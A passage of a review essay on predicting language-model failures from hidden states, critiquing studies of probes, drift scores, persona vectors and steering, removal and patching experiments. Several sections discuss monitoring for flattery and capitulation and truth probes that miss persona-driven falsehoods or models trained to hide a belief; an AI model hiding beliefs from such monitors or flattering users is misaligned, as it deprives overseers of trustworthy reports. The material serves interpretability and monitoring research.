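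Forecasts for whole categories of questions, such as national capitals in Japanese, were less consistent. For two-step questions, the correlation between a category's interference and its accuracy was −0.61 on Llama but not statistically significant on OLMo or Qwen. For the multilingual facts on Llama, the correlation was significant in five of ten languages.

None of the tests on large models includes a text baseline. The two-step questions come from 26 datasets that probably differ a lot in difficulty, and knowing which dataset a question belongs to might predict failure as well as the angles do. For the multilingual facts, the obvious alternative predictor is how well known the subject is. Lu and colleagues point out that they couldn't repeat the word counts they used for SCAN because the training data of large models is usually unavailable, but a classifier that reads the question wouldn't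 need that data.

### Which rule has the model learned?

Two models can give the same answer on every example that resembles their training data and still follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built many such models and tried to predict each one's rule from its attention patterns.

Researchers trained 270 tiny transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. Every string in the training data either was properly nested, like (()()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore get everything right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers only on strings like ))((, which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, and the training data contained none.

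All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On new strings, some followed the nesting rule, some counted brackets, and others fell in between. Another 18, all with a single layer, used only the first bracket. None of them did this on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors, so their accuracy there did not reveal the failure.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that single out positions where more brackets have closed than opened, which prove that a string isn't nested. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with such a head. Of the models that followed the nesting rule, 32% had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

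The 96% partly reflects how common each rule was. Only 2% of the two-layer models leaned strongly towards counting, so predicting nesting for a two-layer model was unlikely to be badly wrong. But the pattern also held among the three-layer models, whose behaviour varied much more, and it provided information that the training settings did not.

In a second task, the models had to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which were always the same word in the training data. Li and colleagues again used an attention pattern to predict which rule a model would follow. Of the models with the pattern, 76% followed the main-clause rule, and 85% of the models that followed that rule had the pattern.

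In the bracket task, an attention head can predict whether a model applies the nesting rule even when the head interferes with that rule. Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of predictive head then got worse at applying the rule to new strings, but models with the more common type got better. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on familiar strings alone would have missed most of the effect. Huang and colleagues built their method on the idea that the parts of a hidden state that control the answer give the most robust predictions, but the more common type of head here predicts well despite interfering with the rule.

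Li and colleagues could establish which patterns go with which rule only because they had hundreds of comparable models. A company that trains one large model doesn't have such a set, so it would have to assume that a pattern found in small models means the same thing in the large one.

### Drift between versions of a model

Models also change after their initial training, when developers fine-tune them or compress them to save memory. A drift score measures this change by comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, whereas drift along the Assistant axis was measured between points in one conversation.

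In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) computes such a score from the distances between prompts' hidden states. With 50 prompts there are 1,225 pairs. Raju measures the distance for each pair in the old and new versions of the model, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. The drift is 1 minus that correlation. Suppose the three pairs formed by three prompts have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the old version, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in the new one. The rank correlation is 0.5, so the drift is 50%.

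Raju compared 23 base models, of 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, with versions trained to follow instructions. The average drift was 25.1% by the new score and 12.9% by CKA, a widely used measure of similarity between hidden states. Raju concludes that the new score is about twice as sensitive, but the two scores have different scales, so the larger number isn't necessarily more informative. The experiment measured only geometry. Instruction training is meant to change a model's behaviour, so a large drift wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

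To connect drift with behaviour, Raju damaged models artificially, for example by adding increasing amounts of noise to 26 models that turn sentences into vectors. In the heading for the comparison with lost accuracy, Raju writes that all the metrics "predict functional degradation equally", but claims that the new score gives an earlier warning. As the noise increased, the new score was the first to pass 5% in 73% of the models, and CKA was never first. However, a score that runs higher will usually cross a fixed threshold sooner, so a fairer test would give each measure its own threshold, set to the same false-alarm rate.

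The false-alarm results are more convincing. Among 124 cases that included harmless changes to the weights, with accuracy falling by less than 1%, Raju's drift score raised an alarm in 6.5% and Procrustes distance, another standard measure, in 38.7%. Even so, a developer with test questions can run them on the new version and measure the lost accuracy directly. The drift score needs no answer key, so it would be most useful when none is available.

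Raju also tried to predict how easily a model can be steered by adding a direction to its hidden states, using a measure of how closely the distances between examples match their labels. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with steering success, on three tasks with 35 to 69 models. These models only turn text into vectors, so "steering" here means shifting a vector and recording how far a classifier's accuracy falls.

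A classifier's starting accuracy limits how far it can fall. On a balanced two-class task, a classifier that starts at 95% can lose 45 points before it is no better than guessing, while one that starts at 60% can lose only 10. Any measure of how well the classes separate should therefore predict the fall, and a standard one, the Fisher discriminant, correlates with it at 0.89 to 0.95. Raju's predictor still has correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after adjusting for two such measures, so it seems to add something. Adjusting for starting accuracy would be a more direct check. On real film reviews, a label-free measure of the consistency of a model's geometry hardly predicted steering, with a correlation of 0.10.

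### Forecasts from the training data

The earliest forecast would come before a developer changes the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, describes *persona vectors*, a method from Chen and colleagues. The method starts with a written description of a trait, such as flattery. The researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then take the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for right and wrong answers.

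Developers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait while the model is in use, and they can also apply it to training examples before fine-tuning. Suppose the model's ordinary responses have an average projection of 1 on the flattery vector, and the responses in the new training data have an average of 3. The developers would then expect training on that data to make the model more flattering.

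The trait may be obvious from the examples, and then a language model that rates them for flattery would give the same warning. The vector would be most useful for training data that seems harmless to a reader but still changes the model's character.

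## Intervention experiments on the predictive directions

Developers can use a persona vector to predict flattery even if the model doesn't use that direction when it flatters. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which can reveal a fever without causing it. To find out whether a predictive direction also contributes to a failure, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes.

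A signal that accompanies failure without helping to cause it can predict failure only while the two keep occurring together, and a new prompt, persona or round of training can separate them. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts directions for traits such as assertiveness under several personas. Each trait's direction depends on the persona, and so does the accuracy of the probes. A signal that helps to produce the behaviour should be more robust, but it can fail too. The causal subspaces that Campos and colleagues tested on Qwen3-Coder transferred fairly well to new programming languages but scored below 0.5 on one new benchmark.

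A signal can also predict a failure well without being its immediate cause. The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) detect whether an earlier value that the model relies on is wrong, for example because it has the wrong unit or is off by one. They scored above 0.91 even on kinds of error absent from their training data. Replacing the wrong value cut the share of cases where the probes fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion. The probes therefore detect wrong values well, but the answer may still be wrong when they stop firing after a repair.

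### Steering, removal and patching

Researchers use three main interventions. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, they are

$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha d \qquad \text{removal: } h - (h \cdot d)\,d \qquad \text{patching: } h_{\text{source}}$$

where each expression replaces the hidden state $h$, and the model then continues as usual. Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. Steering with a dose of $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$, and removal gives $(0, 4)$. Patching copies in a state from another run, such as $(1, -2)$.

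Steering tests whether pushing a model's hidden state along the direction can change its behaviour. A very small push may do nothing, while a very large one in almost any direction can disrupt the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore reports the size of the push, or dose, relative to the typical length of a hidden state. Its direction separated true from false perfectly, but behaviour showed no consistent trend as the dose increased to 8.6% of that length, with 1,000 trials at each dose. However, the model gave no truthful answers in these trials even without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

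Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but the model may still use a direction whose removal doesn't change the output. Suppose both numbers in the state $(2, 2)$ record the same fact, and the model answers YES if their sum is positive. Removing the first number gives $(0, 2)$, and the answer is still YES, although the first number normally contributes half of the sum.

Which direction researchers remove also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the probes' weights had a cosine of only about 0.30 (Llama) or 0.23 (Qwen) with the difference between the two class averages. At a cosine of 0.30, removing the weight direction eliminates everything the probe measures but leaves 95% of the distance between the averages, which the model could still use.

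### A persona from the year 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% at baseline. Truth probes on their hidden states also shifted towards "true".

Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%, which suggests that most of the effect on the model's answers does not come from changing what the model represents as true. For example, if the persona raised the share of false beliefs called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57%.

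This result is surprising given a 2023 finding, cited in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), that interventions along a truth direction can make models more truthful. The two results are compatible, because pushing along a direction can change an answer even if the persona normally changes it in another way.

Ghosh also tested a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that some other feature at that position is responsible, but is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the model may also hold the same information in a form that the removal left intact.

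A lie detector is useful when its reading disagrees with what the model says. Here the probe's reading correlates highly with the model's answer, so it would miss many of the persona's falsehoods. The shift in the reading also seems to have little to do with why the model gives the answer, so the defence that a role-playing model believes its character's claims looks weak in this case.

If a model's answer doesn't depend on a probe's reading, there is also little reason to expect the relationship between them to hold after the prompt or training changes. Researchers at Anthropic found that both prompting a model with false facts and training it on synthetic documents about them can make standard truth probes misclassify those facts. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models told to lie. A developer would have to validate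 a truth probe separately for each of these situations.

### Correct values that don't reach the output

In other experiments, a probe recovers the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to count a word that appeared ten times in a list. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the embedding, including the layer where the wrong answer formed.

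Venkatesh looked for that layer by applying the model's output weights to the hidden state at each depth, which gives a provisional answer at each one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the provisional answer changes from 12 to 8 at the MLP block of layer 14, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Venkatesh concluded that this block overwrites the correct count, and tested this by setting the block's output to zero.

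| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer without the block | 7 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Removing the block never corrects a wrong answer, and it makes the only right answer wrong. For ten words, the main test case, removing it changes nothing. The block clearly influences some answers, but "overwrites the correct count" is too strong. The provisional answer going into the block is 12 at all of these lengths, so it doesn't vary with the count. For lists of 9, 10 and 15 words, the block replaces one wrong answer with another. The count is also just as easy to decode after the block as before it.

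The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B, which starts to fail at ten words. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with its average output over lists of different words. The model then answered 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 10, 11, 12 and 15 words, where it would normally say 14. One answer was right and the other three were off by one.

The probes may not show that the models have counted anything. Venkatesh fitted them on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 identical words, so the count always equals the length of the list, and a probe that recovers only the length would be just as accurate. The count and the length differ in a list of nine apples and a banana, which all five models miscount, but Venkatesh probed only lists of identical words and lists of entirely different ones.

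A decodable count also does not predict which model will succeed. At the final layer, the probe explains 93% of the variation in Llama-3.2-3B, which fails, and 86% and 84% in the two Qwen models that get the count right. A disagreement between the probe's count and the model's answer would be a better warning. In this case, however, the same warning is easier to get from the text, because the failures are the same on every run and Llama-3.2-3B counts correctly as soon as commas separate the words.

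*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied *procedural hallucinations*, where a model answers incorrectly even though the prompt determines the correct answer. A typical prompt states that KEY1 is "apple" and later that KEY2 is "banana", then asks for KEY1. The filler text in between repeats the wrong word a dozen times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right in 20% of trials.

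They trained a probe on the final hidden state to pick the right word from about 50 candidates. On roughly 200 test trials where the model had named a wrong candidate, the probe was correct 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy fell to 39%. On a harder task, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, the probe scored 35% without filler and 12% with it.

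The probe would give almost no advance warning. At the middle layer it was correct in only 8% of the same 256-token errors, so the right word becomes easy to read just before the model answers. The errors may come mostly from a bias towards the repeated word in the final scoring step. That would resemble the miscalibrated threshold that Villuri and colleagues largely repaired by subtracting one constant. Karim and colleagues also don't report how often the probe contradicts a *correct* answer, which anyone using it as an alarm would need to know.

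To locate the fault, the researchers paired each failed run with a run that had the same keys but random filler. They copied one component's output from the random-filler run into the failed run and measured how much of the lost margin between the right and wrong words this restored. The best single component restored 18% in a Qwen model, 23% in a Llama model and 36% in a Gemma model, so no single component explains the whole error.

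Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLP blocks corrupt the answer. But in the last layers of Qwen and Gemma, copying in the MLP output from the good run reduced the margin by about a fifth of the gap. If those blocks caused the error, the copied output should have increased the margin. This result is evidence against the conclusion, at least for those blocks.

Their remedy was far more effective. Restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 to 399 out of 400, but this requires knowing which value the question will ask for. They also designed controls that restate something irrelevant or the wrong value, but they report results only for restating the correct value.

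### Copying states out of written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses patching on a much larger scale, with 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B first reasoned step by step. The researchers then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and checked whether the model now answered correctly. They repeated this for each reasoning token, up to 400 per question.

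On average, 17% of Llama's reasoning states and 28% of Qwen's led to a correct direct answer. For Llama, the share ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on true/false logic expressions. For Qwen, it ranged from 7% on tracking seven shuffled objects to 56% on the same logic expressions.

These shares are lower than the models' accuracy without a patch, which was 46% for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so a copied state is more likely to make a correct direct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. On Qwen's six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of the states worked, which is about the rate expected by chance. Nearly every question had at least one state that worked, but with about 200 attempts per question, some would probably succeed by chance.

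A linear probe predicted which states would work on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Earlier reasoning tokens work more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed by recognising the position. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55 and 0.53. They didn't test how well the token itself would predict the outcome.

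They then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that worked and subtracting half the average of those that failed. Turning the direct prompt's last state to point in this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Both models did better than with full written reasoning (69% and 77%), while writing only about 19 tokens per question.

However, the researchers needed the correct answer to know which states had worked, so each direction may carry information about the answer that nobody would have in ordinary use. As their main control, they turned the state towards the average of the failed states, which lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%. That control has a similar problem, because those states were selected for producing wrong answers. A stricter test would turn the state towards the average of states that lead to one particular wrong answer.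 If this produced that wrong answer as reliably as the original directions produced the correct one, the experiment would show only that the model can be pushed towards any answer.

Two further results suggest that the directions can't yet help with new questions. Using one average direction per task left accuracy at 46% and 50%, and trying to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone gave no gain.

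### Controls and random directions

The three studies of wrong and missing answers use small models, and only the last has a large set of questions.

| Experiment | Models intervened on | Material | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 and 3 billion parameters | One prompt per list length | Block's average output on lists of different words |
| Looking up a key | 2 to 3 billion | About 160 pairs of runs per model | Same keys with random filler |
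| Written reasoning | 7 and 8 billion | 9,120 questions | Failed states and task averages |

A natural control for removal and steering is a random direction of the same size, because any change to the hidden state may alter behaviour a little. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) made this comparison on networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the probe's directions had a small effect, comparable to that of removing random ones.

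A probe can also combine signals that cause the behaviour with signals that only accompany it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into features. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that mattered only to the probe.

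Using random directions as a control is informative only if the experiment measures an outcome that matters. In *Reading the Room* (2026), removing a "confusion" direction from a network that predicts its surroundings lowered the probe's score more than removing any of 50 random directions did, which is unsurprising if the probe reads along that direction. The network's error in predicting the next step is a more important measure, and it didn't clearly change in any of five training runs.

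Predictive accuracy may be a rough guide to which directions are worth testing. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer, in three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the weaker one was a statistically significant predictor. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but the results show that a significant probe result is weak evidence of a causal role.

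### What the interventions imply for prediction

If removing a direction changes how often the model fails, the predictor is at least partly detecting something the model uses. That makes the predictor worth trying on new data, but its accuracy there still has to be measured, because the model may fail for other reasons.

A null intervention result doesn't make a predictor less accurate on the data where it worked. Kirin's probe remained useful for ranking attempts even though steering with probe-derived directions failed, and Kortukov and colleagues' sentence selection works whether or not the probe's direction is causal. But after a null result like Ghosh's, developers shouldn't treat the probe's reading as the belief behind an answer, and they have more reason to retest the probe whenever the persona or training changes.

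The counting and key-lookup results support using an alarm that compares the probe's answer with the model's, if the possible answers are known and the false-alarm rate is acceptable. The patching results support predicting only whether a copied state will produce the right answer. They don't yet provide a way to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly by itself.
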